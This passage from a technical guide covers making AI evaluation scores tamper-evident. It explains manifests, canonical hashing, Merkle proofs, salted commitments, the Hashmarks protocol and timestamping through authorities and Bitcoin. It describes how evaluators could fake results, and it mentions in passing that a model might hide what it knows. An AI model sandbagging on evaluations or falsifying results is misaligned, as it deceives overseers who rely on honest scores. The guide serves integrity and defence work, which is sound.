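| Model identifier | Exact version, provider, date and time of the run | Which model earned the score |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how random the output is), length limit, random seed, attempts per item | Whether 412 came from one attempt per item or the best of several |
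| Transcripts | Every response, including failed and repeated attempts | Whether the model gave the answer that the evaluator graded |
| Scoring code | The grader, and any judge model with its prompt | Whether a change in grading produced the extra point |
| Per-item scores | One row per item | Which item accounts for the extra point |
| Exclusions | Dropped items, with the reason and date for each | Whether the evaluator dropped items because the model failed them |
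| Summary table | The published figures and their formulas | Whether the figures ever followed from the item scores |

Exclusions matter even for a change this small. If the evaluator drops one item that the model failed, the score becomes 412 out of 499, or 82.57%, which also rounds to 82.6%. Item counts help reveal such exclusions. *JudgeArena* (2026), which describes software for evaluations where one language model judges others, stores the number of items in a manifest for each run. If the score file has a different number of rows, something interrupted or filtered the run. The public release for *MemStrata* includes a check that every question is present and that the saved judgements add up to the reported score. The check calls no model, so it can't show whether a new run would give the same answers.

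A model's name may not identify the version that was tested. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for tests of language models in software engineering, warns that a commercial model's behaviour can change while its identifier stays the same. It therefore asks for the date and time of the run and any available snapshot information. An evaluator can also hash the files of a downloadable model, but has to trust the company about which version answered if the model runs behind a company's interface.

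Recording how the software selected the items does not replace hashing the items themselves. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a widely used evaluation package, and compared the results with the official ones item by item. On one benchmark, the official run and the rerun followed the same selection procedure but had no items in common, because the software that prepared the data had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official transcripts for the Pythia models were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced text and scored slightly above zero. A reader who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models had improved.

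Formulas belong in the manifest because the same metric name can refer to different calculations. Batzner and colleagues give perplexity values of both 5.4687 and 8.7939 for Llama-2-7B on the same data. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Both calculations use the same total error, but the first divides it by the number of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and the second by the number of words.

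An evaluator who doesn't know a setting should mark it as unknown in the manifest, since a reader may take a blank to mean the default. Batzner and colleagues mark such gaps in their records. Averaged over the 31 formats they collected, only 23% of results include the temperature. Some evaluations also need fields that the table omits. Lan and colleagues timed their three scanners but kept no details of the processor, memory or storage, and they caution against comparing the times with those from other machines.

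Transcripts cause the most confidentiality problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on a restricted-access benchmark and stored only a hash of each prompt. A check before publication still found 5,669 matches with the restricted questions in 198 files, because the models had repeated the questions in their reasoning. The project released derived data openly and put the raw transcripts under the benchmark's access terms. A manifest can still list the hashes of restricted files, so a researcher who later gains access can check the files against it.

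Repeated attempts need hashes too. If the evaluator runs item 137 again and keeps only the better answer, the stored transcript will be genuine but misleading. *VCT* (2026) proposes putting conversations with language models in Merkle trees and treating an edited message or regenerated response as a change that others can verify. A simpler precaution is to number the attempts and hash all of them.

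### Why identical data can give different hashes

A hash function takes bytes as input, and the same information can be stored as different bytes. These two lines contain the same result for item 137:

```
{"item": 137, "score": 0.0, "seconds": 4.50}
{"seconds":4.5,"item":137,"score":0}
```

Two files can hold the same data but have different hashes because their spacing, key order and number formats differ. Line endings can also change the hash. Windows programs often end a line with two characters where Linux programs use one, and Git can convert between them when someone downloads a repository. So can accented letters, since Unicode, the standard for encoding text, allows "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent.

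Two people who zip the same 500 transcripts will probably get archives with different hashes, because a zip file stores each file's modification time and also depends on the file order and compression settings. It is safer to hash the individual files and use the archive only to bundle them.

Hash mismatches caused only by formatting are false alarms. A reader who has seen several may ignore a mismatch caused by a real change to the data, and a dishonest publisher who altered a score can blame the mismatch on formatting.

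### Frozen bytes, canonical JSON and UNF

The simplest remedy is to freeze the exact bytes. The evaluator hashes the file once, keeps that file and never saves it again from an editor or spreadsheet. This works for any format and detects every change, but the evaluator has to copy any data that comes from a changing source. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) tests a program that predicts which medical topics will grow. For the test, Gracia froze the PubMed database of medical literature as 1,334 files with nearly 40 million records. Running the same program on the data with later updates gave the same twenty topics for 2025, but eight of them changed position. A manifest that pointed to the live database would have left that difference unexplained.

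Canonicalization instead converts the data to an agreed form before hashing. For JSON, the text format in the example above, Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, give the rules. The program removes spaces between elements, sorts the keys, writes numbers in a fixed way and encodes the result as UTF-8. Both versions of the line then become:

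```
{"item":137,"score":0,"seconds":4.5}
```

The scheme keeps the order of lists and the text inside quotation marks, so "4.50" as text stays "4.50", and the two forms of "é" still give different hashes. It stores each number in 64 bits, so very precise numbers lose some information. For example, 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. Whole numbers above about 9 quadrillion, which can include random seeds, may also be rounded, so Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. The program must stop with an error if a score is "not a number", a value some software uses for a failed item. The document is informational and not an official internet standard, although several open-source programs implement it.

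The Universal Numerical Fingerprint (UNF) goes further and ignores the file format. Dataverse, software that many research data archives run, computes it for tables. According to Dataverse's *Universal Numerical Fingerprint (UNF)*, the same data saved in the statistics programs SPSS and Stata will have the same fingerprint. Dataverse's *UNF Version 6* describes the method:

1. Round each number to seven significant digits and write it in a fixed notation. Cut each text after 128 characters.
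2. Join the values of a column in order, hash them with SHA-256 and keep the first 128 bits.
3. Sort the fingerprints of the columns and apply the method again to get one fingerprint for the table.

In the example, the fingerprint of the score column would change when item 137's score goes from 0 to 1. It would also change if someone reordered the rows, but not if they reordered the columns.

These choices suit a researcher checking that a file conversion did not damage the data, but they are much less suitable against an evaluator who wants to hide an edit. A transcript usually states its final answer at the end, well past the 128th character, so the evaluator could replace the answer without changing the fingerprint. The method also hashes a column's values without its heading, so in a table with one column per model, swapping two models' names would not change the fingerprint either. A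 128-bit hash is weak against someone who prepares both versions of the data, since finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^64 attempts. The specification allows 256 bits, but Dataverse never uses that option.

Different programs may also compute different fingerprints for the same data. The specification is still marked as a draft, and it gives pi at five digits as 3.1415, although its rounding rule gives 3.1416. The documentation of *unf*, a package for the statistics language R, warns that the Dataverse Network software may handle zeros and FALSE values incorrectly. This could affect the example, whose score column contains 88 zeros.

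A reader therefore needs to know what kind of hash an archive displays. Philip Durbin explained in a 2019 discussion, *How does UNF (and MD5) work in Dataverse?*, that Dataverse gives a UNF only to tables it has successfully imported. It also gives every file an ordinary checksum, by default MD5, which no longer resists collisions. The DDI Alliance's *DataFingerprintType* includes a flag for whether a hash covers the data in any format or only the file as it stands. A manifest could use the same distinction.

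| | Frozen bytes | Canonical JSON | UNF version 6, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable data | Any file | JSON | Tables |
| Harmless changes it tolerates | None | Spacing, key order, number notation | File format, column order |
| Real changes it can miss | None | Digits beyond 64-bit precision | Digits after the seventh, text after 128 characters, column headings |
| What a checker needs | The original file and a hash program | A program that follows RFC 8785 | A compatible UNF program |

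For evaluations, the best default is to hash frozen bytes, and to use canonical JSON for the manifest and for short entries that several programs will write. An evaluator can also publish both an exact and a normalized hash of each item, as *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful and harmless add-ons for AI agents, does for its 9,740 items. If only the exact hash fails to match, the difference is probably in formatting.

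### Finding one changed item among 500

If all 500 scores are in one file, a mismatched hash shows only that something in the file changed. To learn that the change was in item 137, the reader would need the old file. If each item is hashed separately, the reader can find the changed one without the old file.

An entry for each item could contain its identifier and score, with hashes of the question, the key and the transcript. In canonical JSON, the entry for item 137 looks like this:

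```
{"id":137,"item":"<hash>","key":"<hash>","score":0,"transcript":"<hash>"}
```

Labelled fields or fixed lengths keep different records from producing the same string. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on tampering with audio training data, builds its entries by joining the identifier, the label and two file hashes. If an evaluator joined identifiers and answers of varying length in this way, item 13 with the answer 72 would give the same string as item 137 with the answer 2.

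The evaluator puts the 500 entries in a Merkle tree and lodges the root with a witness. An inclusion proof for item 137 then takes nine hashes, or 288 bytes with SHA-256. (With the tree rules used earlier, the last four items need only seven.)

The same nine hashes can show that no other entry changed. The reader combines them with the old entry for item 137 to get the old root, then with the new entry to get the new root. Each of the other 499 entries lies under one of the nine hashes, so if any of them had changed, at least one hash would be different and the same nine could not produce both roots.

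The two entries also narrow the cause. If the hashes of the question, key and transcript are the same and only the score differs, the evaluator has changed the grader or the score itself. The hash of the scoring code in the manifest shows whether the grader changed. A reader with the transcript can then run the new grader and see whether it accepts the answer.

This works only if someone can supply the old entries or their hashes. A reader who has only the old root can learn no more from it than from a single file hash. The evaluator should therefore publish all 500 entry hashes (16,000 bytes) when it first publishes the score. Readers can check any later copy of the list by recomputing the root and comparing it with the old one, so they don't have to trust whoever supplied the copy.

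At this size, a tree isn't strictly necessary, because the evaluator could hash the list itself and lodge that hash. Lindemann and Krause (2021), in *A proposal for a human-readable fingerprint of scientific datasets*, similarly suggest computing one master checksum from the checksums of all the files and printing it in the journal article. A reader checking one item would need the whole list, but that is only 16,000 bytes. A tree becomes more useful with millions of entries, or when the evaluator wants to send a short proof with each one.

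### Guessing attacks and salts

Separate hashes are easier to attack than a single hash of the whole answer key. If a test has 500 multiple-choice items with four options each, and the evaluator publishes an unsalted hash of each answer, an ordinary computer can recover the entire key in well under a second by computing at most 2,000 hashes. A single hash of all 500 answers would leave 4^500 possible files, but someone who already knew all but ten of the answers would have only about a million combinations to try.

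An unpublished score is just as easy to guess. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, from 0.0 to 100.0. With 500 equally weighted items, there are only 501 possible scores. If an evaluator lodges an unsalted hash of "82.4" before an announcement, anyone who sees the hash can find the score by hashing every possible value.

A salt prevents this, as long as the evaluator keeps it secret. Gracia uses a random 16-byte salt for each line of the two most recent sealed prediction lists. Gracia can then open one prediction and keep the others closed, though being able to choose which to reveal creates another problem. Each item needs its own salt, because with a shared one, opening item 1 would reveal the salt for the other 499, and items with identical contents would have identical hashes.

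All the salts should also have the same length. Otherwise the evaluator might later claim that the boundary between salt and content was in a different place.

The evaluator can store the salts in a file next to the private data, which takes 16,000 bytes for 500 salts of 32 bytes each. Or it can keep one 32-byte secret key and compute each salt from the key and the item's identifier with HMAC, a standard function for hashing with a key. Revealing the salt for item 137 then gives away neither the key nor the other salts. But anyone who obtains the key can compute all 500 salts, and the evaluator can't recover them if it loses the key.

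If a salt leaks, outsiders can guess the answers, but the commitment is still binding, so the evaluator can't replace the answers. If the salt is lost, the answers stay hidden, but the evaluator can no longer prove that they match the old hash, even if it still has every file, because trying all possible values of a 16-byte salt would take up to 2^128 attempts. At least one other person should therefore have a copy of the salts, and a sealed deposit could include them.

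### Hashmarks: publishing answers only as hashes

Secret salts let the evaluator prove later what the answers were, but nobody else can use the hashes to grade a model until the salts are revealed. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes an alternative for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The questions are public, but the answers are published only as hashes, so a developer can check its model's answers without receiving the correct ones. The protocol has four steps.

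1. Experts write questions and answers. Each expert hashes the answers with a deliberately slow function, using the question as the salt, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer those they can, leave the rest empty and return their answers in hashed form.
3. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered and those on which the hashes disagree. The auditor never needs to see a readable answer.
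4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. A developer hashes its model's answers in the same way and counts the matches.

The salt has a more limited purpose here because it is public. It stops an attacker from using one precomputed table of hashed answers on every question, but not from guessing the answer to a particular question. The slow hash function has to protect against such guessing. Bricman suggests argon2id, a password-hashing function, with settings that allow about one hash per minute on one core of a consumer processor.

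At that speed, an attacker can try all four options of a multiple-choice question in four minutes, so such questions remain unsuitable. Trying a list of 10,000 chemical names would take one core about a week, but 100 cores less than two hours. The slow hash also delays honest users, since grading one model on 500 questions would take a single core more than eight hours. Bricman accepts that a determined attacker can find some answers, and aims only to make the search take more effort than other ways of getting the information.

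Language models make guessing more efficient. An attacker can ask a model for its hundred most likely answers and test those first, which may succeed even when the model's first answer is usually wrong. The protocol's only defences are the slow function and the salt. A match confirms the correct answer for the attacker, which the model couldn't do, even if Bricman is right that a model which finds the answer in a hundred tries already had part of the knowledge. This weakness has probably grown since 2023, as models have become better at guessing.

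Exact matching also limits the questions a hashmark can include. An answer that differs by one character counts as completely wrong, so each question needs a single accepted spelling. Bricman suggests using chemical names as answers, or structures in SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as text. But one molecule can have several valid SMILES strings, so the experts would also have to agree on a canonical form. Explanations, plans and working code don't fit the format, though they may be better evidence of dangerous abilities.

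The questions themselves can draw attention to a dangerous topic. Bricman considers adding harmless questions as decoys, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90% and still get every sensitive one wrong. Bricman's method also doesn't protect against a model that hides what it knows or a developer that lies about the result.

A hashmark also lets later readers detect a changed answer if an external witness holds a copy of the published file, because changing an answer changes its hash. It doesn't protect the model's score in this way. The paper reports no experiment or finished hashmark, and no later benchmark appears to have adopted the protocol. Most evaluators would do better with secret random salts, unless outsiders need to grade their own models before the answers become public.

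### Issuing a corrected version

Suppose the cause of the change in item 137 was an error in the grader. The key had 4.5, the model answered 4.50, and the grader compared them as text and marked the answer wrong. The evaluator can correct this without hiding the earlier result:

1. Keep the first manifest and all its files unchanged.
2. Run the repaired grader on all 500 stored transcripts, since the same error may have affected other items.
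3. Write a second manifest that contains the hash of the first, the reason for the correction and a list of what changed.
4. Lodge its hash with the same witnesses as before, and print the version and hash beside the new score.

The start of the second manifest might look like this:

```
{
  "test": "example-500",
  "version": 2,
  "previous": "<SHA-256 of manifest 1>",
  "reason": "Grader rejected 4.50 where the key has 4.5",
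  "changed": ["scoring_code", "item_scores", "summary"]
}
```

Entries that haven't changed should keep their old salts. If they got new salts, all 500 hashes would be different and nobody could see that only one item had changed. The entry for item 137 should get a new salt wherever it uses one, so that opening the new version doesn't help anyone guess the old contents.

The manifest's own hash has to be stored somewhere else, because adding it would change the manifest and so its hash. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes evaluation plans that carry their own SHA-256 hash in the header, which a script checks at every commit. Storing the hash in the file it covers requires a rule for leaving it out of the calculation. Putting the first manifest's hash in the second manifest avoids the need for that rule.

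Some benchmarks already have strict version rules. In *BulkPR-Bench* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle queues of proposed code changes, any change to the files covered by a version creates a new version, and the project repeats the affected checks for leaks and errors. Its planned release ties the results to a version tag and the hash of a manifest. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI payment agents, never changes a round of test scenarios after publication and labels each reported number with its round, so readers can trace a figure copied into another paper to the right data.

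Readers can follow a chain of versions only backwards, because each manifest contains the hash of the previous one and can't include a later hash that doesn't exist yet. Someone who finds the old report with 82.4% therefore needs the publication log to learn about the correction. The chain also doesn't prevent an evaluator from leaving out an embarrassing version, or from creating a split view, with two different second versions whose manifests contain the same first hash. Detecting either depends on the records that outside witnesses hold.

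Gracia's withdrawn lists illustrate the first problem. Their hashes remain anchored in the Bitcoin blockchain, and a later manifest records each withdrawal. But Gracia keeps the manifests private, so for now readers can't check those records or see what each withdrawn list contained.

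## Getting a date from an outside party

Once the manifest is ready, the evaluator needs someone else to date its hash. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) mentions an old method for paper, in which people mail themselves a letter and leave it sealed so that the postmark shows the contents are at least that old. For a digital file, a company can sign the hash together with the time, a service can link it to other customers' hashes, or the evaluator can anchor it in the Bitcoin blockchain. All three methods need only the hash, so the test items stay private.

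### A signed date from a timestamp authority

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually called RFC 3161, specifies the most common method of getting a date from an outside party. The evaluator could use it to date the manifest of the 500-item test.

1. The evaluator's software hashes the manifest. It sends the authority the hash, the name of the hash function and a nonce, which is a large random number that it uses only once.
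2. The authority checks that it accepts this hash function and that the hash has the right length. It doesn't examine the hash in any other way.
3. The authority returns a token containing the same hash and nonce, the time, a serial number and an identifier for its policy. It signs the token with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
4. The evaluator checks the signature, the hash and the nonce, and confirms that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate. A matching nonce shows that the reply is not a copy of an old one.

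With the free program OpenSSL, the whole exchange takes three commands:

```
openssl ts -query -data manifest.json -sha256 -cert -out manifest.tsq
curl -H "Content-Type: application/timestamp-query" \
     --data-binary @manifest.tsq <authority> -o manifest.tsr
openssl ts -verify -data manifest.json -in manifest.tsr -CAfile root.pem
```

A later reader needs only the last command, the manifest, the token and the authority's root certificate, and should get the certificate from somewhere other than the evaluator.

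The standard forbids the authority to identify the requester in the token, so the token shows that somebody had the hash at that time, but not who. An evaluator who wants its name attached should sign the manifest first and then timestamp the signed file.

Tokens can be precise to a second or better. The authority can also state how accurate the time is, so a token for 14:20:05 with an accuracy of one second means that the authority created it between 14:20:04 and 14:20:06. Two such tokens show which came first only if their times are more than two seconds apart, the sum of the two accuracies, or if one authority issued both and guarantees their order. Several authorities issue tokens for free, but those with a special legal status in the EU usually charge.

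The reader has to trust the timestamping authority's clock and its honesty. An authority that wanted to help a customer could sign a token with last year's date, and the signature would still be valid.

### Leaked keys and expired certificates

A thief who obtains the authority's key can also issue backdated tokens. Adams and colleagues require the authority's certificate to be revoked after a leak, and from then on nobody can rely on any token signed with that key. Even genuine tokens from years before the theft become unreliable, because a reader can't distinguish them from backdated forgeries. A complete record of the tokens the authority issued may help readers tell the two apart. The evaluator can also get tokens from two authorities at the start, so that a forger would need both keys.

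An authority that closes in an orderly way also has its certificate revoked, but with a reason code such as "cessation of operation", and tokens from before the revocation remain valid. If the revocation entry has no reason code, every token signed with the key is invalid under the standard, so an administrative oversight at a closing company could invalidate all its customers' dates.

Certificates also expire, usually after some years. Expiry doesn't make an old date wrong, but the issuer may stop publishing whether the certificate was revoked, so a later reader can't rule out that the signing key leaked. The evaluator should save the certificates and the current revocation list with the token, and get a new timestamp before the old certificate expires.

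### Linking a hash to other customers' hashes

Haber and Stornetta wanted a timestamping service that could not give a false date, even deliberately. Their solution puts part of each customer's certificate into the next customer's.

Suppose a law firm makes request 41, the evaluator makes request 42 and a chemistry laboratory makes request 43. The service signs this certificate for the evaluator:

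```
C42 = (42, t42, id42, y42, L42)
L42 = (t41, id41, y41, H(L41))
```

Here t is the time, id is the customer's number, y is the hash the customer submitted, H is a hash function and L is the linking information. When request 43 arrives, the service also tells the evaluator which customer made it. The laboratory's certificate then contains y42.

If the evaluator and the service later conspire to replace y42, the laboratory still has a certificate with the original value. Anyone who doubts the date can ask the laboratory for its certificate, then ask customer 44 for theirs, and continue for as long as they like. The service also can't issue a certificate dated next month, because it would have to contain hashes that customers haven't sent yet.

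The owner of an ordinary hash-chained ledger can rebuild the chain after a change, but the service can't, because other people already hold the later certificates.

The conspirators could still prepare a false chain longer than anyone is willing to follow. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* also describes a collusion attack on the scheme. Because customers lose files and go out of business, Haber and Stornetta offer a variant that links each request to the next k requests, so that any one of k customers can confirm it.

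They also propose a method that needs no central service. A fixed formula turns the evaluator's hash into a list of k other users, each of whom signs the hash and the time. If a fraction ε of users would sign a false date, an evaluator who wants one has to try about (1/ε)^k hashes to find one that selects only those users. The evaluator can get a new hash just by adding a space to the manifest, so k has to be large. With half the users dishonest and k = 80, it would take about 2^80 attempts. Log witnesses have a similar role today, although a reader normally chooses them from a fixed list.

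### Printing a hash in a newspaper

Following a chain of certificates is slow when the nearest trustworthy one is thousands of requests away. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposes arranging the requests in a Merkle tree instead. The service publishes only the root for each period, and each customer keeps an inclusion proof.

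They suggested publishing the hash in a daily newspaper advertisement, which many libraries would keep on microfilm. To change the date of a hash, a forger would have to alter all those copies. Decades later, a reader can check the date using the manifest, the inclusion proof and the newspaper, without relying on the timestamping service. Surety, the company Haber and Stornetta founded, began printing hashes in *The New York Times* in the 1990s.

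A printed hash gives the date of the issue, so it is precise to a day in a daily advertisement and to a week in a weekly one. The service can close its trees more often. May (1994) quotes a message about a planned service of this kind that would close them at intervals of less than a minute and make the roots widely available. A reader can use this finer timing only if an independent party recorded the roots as they appeared.

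All the customers share the cost of the advertisement. An evaluator who publishes one major report a year could also buy their own small advertisement and print the hash in it. Either way, the reader has to trust the hash function and be able to find the printed value. Haber and Stornetta similarly write in a later abstract, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, that the method depends on certain hash values being reliably available.

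### Anchoring in Bitcoin with OpenTimestamps

OpenTimestamps, an open-source project led by the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, uses the Bitcoin blockchain in place of the newspaper. Bitcoin's miners add a block of transactions about every ten minutes. Each block's 80-byte header contains the hash of the previous header, the root of a Merkle tree over the block's transactions, and a time. To change an old block, an attacker would have to redo the computing work for it and every later block faster than the rest of the network adds new ones.

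Anyone can place a hash in a Bitcoin transaction by paying the fee. To avoid a fee for every file, OpenTimestamps has calendar servers, which collect hashes from many users and put them into one transaction.

1. The evaluator runs `ots stamp manifest.json`. The software hashes the manifest, mixes in random data so that the calendars don't see the file's own hash, and sends the result to several calendars.
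2. Each calendar adds it to a Merkle tree and returns a pending proof. According to Todd, this takes about a second.
3. The calendar places the root of its tree in a Bitcoin transaction.
4. A miner includes the transaction in a block.
5. The evaluator runs `ots upgrade manifest.json.ots`. The software fetches the remaining hashes, which lead from the calendar's tree to the block header, and saves them in the proof file. The proof is now complete.

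To verify the timestamp, a reader hashes the manifest, follows the steps in the proof and compares the result with the Merkle root in the Bitcoin block header. According to OpenTimestamps, users should expect to wait a few hours for Bitcoin to confirm a timestamp.

Until then, the evaluator depends on the calendars. If they all disappeared before step 5, the transaction might be in the blockchain, but the evaluator would lack the hashes that connect it to the manifest. The evaluator should therefore upgrade the proof within a few days and store it with the manifest. Readers should not treat a pending proof as a date.

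After the upgrade, nobody needs the calendars. A dishonest calendar can put two conflicting trees into the blockchain, but it can't insert a hash into a block that miners have already produced. The reader relies on the hash function and on the difficulty of rewriting Bitcoin's history. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026) recommends waiting for six confirmations, meaning the block and five more, which takes about an hour. It also warns against relying on a block explorer, a website that displays blockchain data, because it reports a chain without showing the computational work behind it. A careful reader needs a program that checks the chain of block headers directly.

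The proof stays small even when many users share a transaction. If a calendar combines a million hashes, the tree has 20 levels, because 2^20 is 1,048,576 and 2^19 is only about half that. Each level adds one 32-byte hash to the proof:

```
20 hashes x 32 bytes = 640 bytes
```

The complete proof is somewhat larger because it also contains the other bytes of the transaction, the path from the transaction to the block header, and short instructions for combining the hashes. In a block with 4,000 transactions, the path adds another 12 hashes, or 384 bytes.

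The calendars are free and require no registration, according to OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard*. Their operators can afford to charge nothing because a transaction costs the same whether the root covers one hash or a million. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd used the system to timestamp 750 million files. If all of them were in a single tree, each file's proof would need only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

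### How exact a Bitcoin date is

Miners set the time in each block header themselves, within two limits. The time has to be later than the median time of the previous eleven blocks, and the computers that check the blockchain reject a block whose time is more than about two hours ahead of their own clocks.

A block's timestamp can even be earlier than that of the block before it. In Fassbender's example, block 156114, the difference is about two hours.

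A block time that is too early matters most for a timestamp, because it makes a file look older than it is. When blocks arrive every ten minutes, the median of the previous eleven is the time of the sixth block back, which is about an hour old. A single dishonest miner could therefore date a block roughly an hour too early. The possible error is larger when blocks arrive slowly, and miners who together produced most of the recent blocks could increase it further. Todd (2016), in *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, asked other Bitcoin developers to review a method for handling this uncertainty.

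In practice, a Bitcoin timestamp is good evidence of the day but not the hour. The OpenTimestamps software rounds block times to the nearest day. Because block times are imprecise, Fassbender takes the proof to establish only the block's position in the chain, and treats the clock time as information for human readers.

### "No later than" and "no earlier than"

A timestamp proves only that a file existed no later than a certain time, as Casatta (2016) told a Bitcoin workshop. If an evaluator writes an answer key in January and timestamps it in June, the timestamp will have a June date and won't show whether the key was written in January or five minutes before the timestamp.

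To show that a file is no older than a certain time, the evaluator has to include something that nobody could have known earlier. Bayer and colleagues explain that a document reporting an unpredictable event must have been created after the event, and that an event that depends on a document must happen after the document was created. A photograph of someone holding that day's newspaper relies on the first of these facts.

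A randomness beacon is a convenient source of unpredictable values. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology designed one that publishes a new 512-bit value every minute. The evaluator copies the latest value and its published time into the manifest before hashing the manifest. A Bitcoin block hash also works, since nobody can know it before a miner produces the block.

Suppose the evaluator copies a beacon value published at 14:00:00 into the manifest, hashes the manifest and gets a timestamp token for 14:20:05, accurate to within one second. The evaluator must have finished the manifest between 14:00:00 and 14:20:06, an interval of 20 minutes and 6 seconds.

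The interval is wider with Bitcoin. Suppose the evaluator uses the hash of a block timed at 13:50. That time could be up to two hours ahead of the real time, so the safe lower limit is 11:50. If the manifest's own hash then enters a block timed at 19:10, the real time could be about an hour later, so the upper limit is roughly 20:10.

| Value in the manifest | Outside date | Earliest | Latest | Width |
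|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon, 14:00 | Authority's token, 14:20:05 | 14:00:00 | 14:20:06 | 20 min 6 s |
| Beacon, 14:00 | Bitcoin block, 19:10 | 14:00 | about 20:10 | about 6 h 10 min |
| Block hash, 13:50 | Authority's token, 14:20:05 | about 11:50 | 14:20:06 | about 2 h 30 min |
| Block hash, 13:50 | Bitcoin block, 19:10 | about 11:50 | about 20:10 | about 8 h 20 min |

A reader who uses the beacon also has to trust that its operator didn't give the evaluator the value in advance.

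All these intervals date the manifest and not the evaluation run. The evaluator could have run the model in March, kept the transcripts, and added a fresh beacon value to the manifest in June. The hashes of the March transcripts would be in a manifest that provably dates from June. Putting the value in every prompt brings it closer to the run, but an evaluator willing to forge transcripts could insert it afterwards. (A beacon can also choose which items a reader checks, which is a separate use.)

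Haber and Stornetta described the same limit in 1991. They wrote that if any time can pass between creating a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only against backdating. Their exception was an event that includes its own timestamp, such as a telephone exchange that needs linking information from the last call before it can process the next one. An evaluation could work this way if the model's provider signed each response with the time and the hash of the previous response. The evaluator can't arrange this alone, because the responses come from the provider's servers.

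A claim of pre-registration has to show that the grading rules came before the answers. To do this, the latest possible date for the rules must be before the earliest possible date for the answers. The model's release date can sometimes serve as the second date. If an evaluator timestamps its rules on 3 May and a company releases the model on 10 May, the rules came first, unless the evaluator had early access.

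Evaluators can keep the delay between a run and its timestamp short by automatically timestamping every manifest the same day. Haber and Stornetta recommend such a routine to companies, because an employee may not know which documents will be embarrassing until it is too late to change them. They also suggest putting each day's hashes in a log and timestamping only the log, which saves money and can reveal whether someone has destroyed a document.

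### Renewing a date over decades

Someone may need to verify a 2026 timestamp in 2056. By then the authority's certificate will have expired, and researchers may have found a way to produce collisions in the hash function. Bitcoin proofs have no certificate to expire, but they also depend on a hash function, SHA-256.

An evaluator can protect an old timestamp by having it timestamped again while it is still secure. Suppose an evaluator has a token from 2026 and gets a second one in 2035 that covers it. If someone steals the first authority's key in 2040, the thief can forge new tokens with a 2026 date, but the second token still shows that the evaluator's original existed by 2035, before the theft.

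The weakness determines what the new timestamp has to cover. In 1992, Bayer and colleagues showed that it should cover the document and the old certificate together, correcting Haber and Stornetta's view a year earlier that timestamping the certificate was enough. The old certificate contains only a hash of the document. Once collisions are possible, a dishonest evaluator who had prepared two answer keys with the same old hash could present either one with the certificate, even if the certificate itself had a new timestamp. A new timestamp that also covers the document, using a stronger hash function, would fit only one of the keys.

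RFC 4998, an IETF standard from 2007, turns this into a file format called an evidence record. When a signature or certificate is about to weaken, the archive gets a new timestamp over the latest one and doesn't need to rehash the files. When the hash function is about to weaken, the archive has to hash all the files again with a new function, combine the results with the earlier timestamps, and have the new hash tree timestamped. One timestamp can cover thousands of files. A reader checks that each timestamp was still valid when the next one was made.

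The second kind of renewal requires the files themselves. If an outside party holds only hashes, it can't renew them when the hash function weakens, so someone has to keep the data for as long as the date matters.

Anchoring can also protect a token issued by an authority. An email titled *Open Timestamps* suggests timestamping the authority's signature in Bitcoin, because a signature is more trustworthy if a reader can tell when it was made. *Distributed Ledger Time-Stamp* (Cisbani, Ribaudo and Damiano, 2026), an Internet-Draft and not a standard, proposes a way to store such evidence inside the token so that existing software can still read the token.

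### Legal effect in the European Union

The EU's eIDAS regulation (No 910/2014) distinguishes ordinary electronic timestamps from qualified ones. Under Article 41, a court can't reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is electronic or isn't qualified, but the court decides how much weight to give it. For a qualified timestamp, the court presumes that the date and time are accurate and that the data has not changed, so anyone who disputes this has to provide evidence. Every member state has to recognise a qualified timestamp issued in another.

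Only a provider approved by a national supervisor can issue qualified timestamps, so following RFC 3161 isn't enough. Member states publish lists of approved providers and services, and an evaluator should check that the particular service it uses is listed.

A 2024 amendment (Regulation 2024/1183) added rules for electronic ledgers. A court presumes that the entries in a qualified ledger are intact and in the correct chronological order. This presumption is weaker for dating than the one for timestamps, because it covers the order of the entries but not the exact time of each. A ledger can qualify only if approved providers create and manage it, so Bitcoin, which no company manages, does not qualify. A party can still submit a Bitcoin proof as evidence, but may need an expert to explain it to the court.

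These presumptions don't cover whether the file's contents are true. If an evaluator gets a qualified timestamp for a report with an invented score, the court will presume only that the report existed at the stamped time and has not changed since.

### A proposal to anchor SCITT receipts

Fassbender's proposal for anchoring in Bitcoin addresses a gap in SCITT, the IETF architecture for logging signed statements. A SCITT service itself records when each statement was registered, so a dishonest operator could backdate an entry. Fassbender's main example is an AI laboratory that registers its model weights and safety evaluations. In that example, regulators ask how they can know that the laboratory didn't register the weights after the evaluation was public and backdate them.

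Under the proposal, the service would hash each signed statement and anchor the hash through OpenTimestamps, or anchor the root of its log at intervals. If the block containing the anchor is older than the published evaluation, the regulators know that the statement is older too. This dates the weights only if the statement contains their hash, and the regulators would still need other evidence that the laboratory tested those weights.

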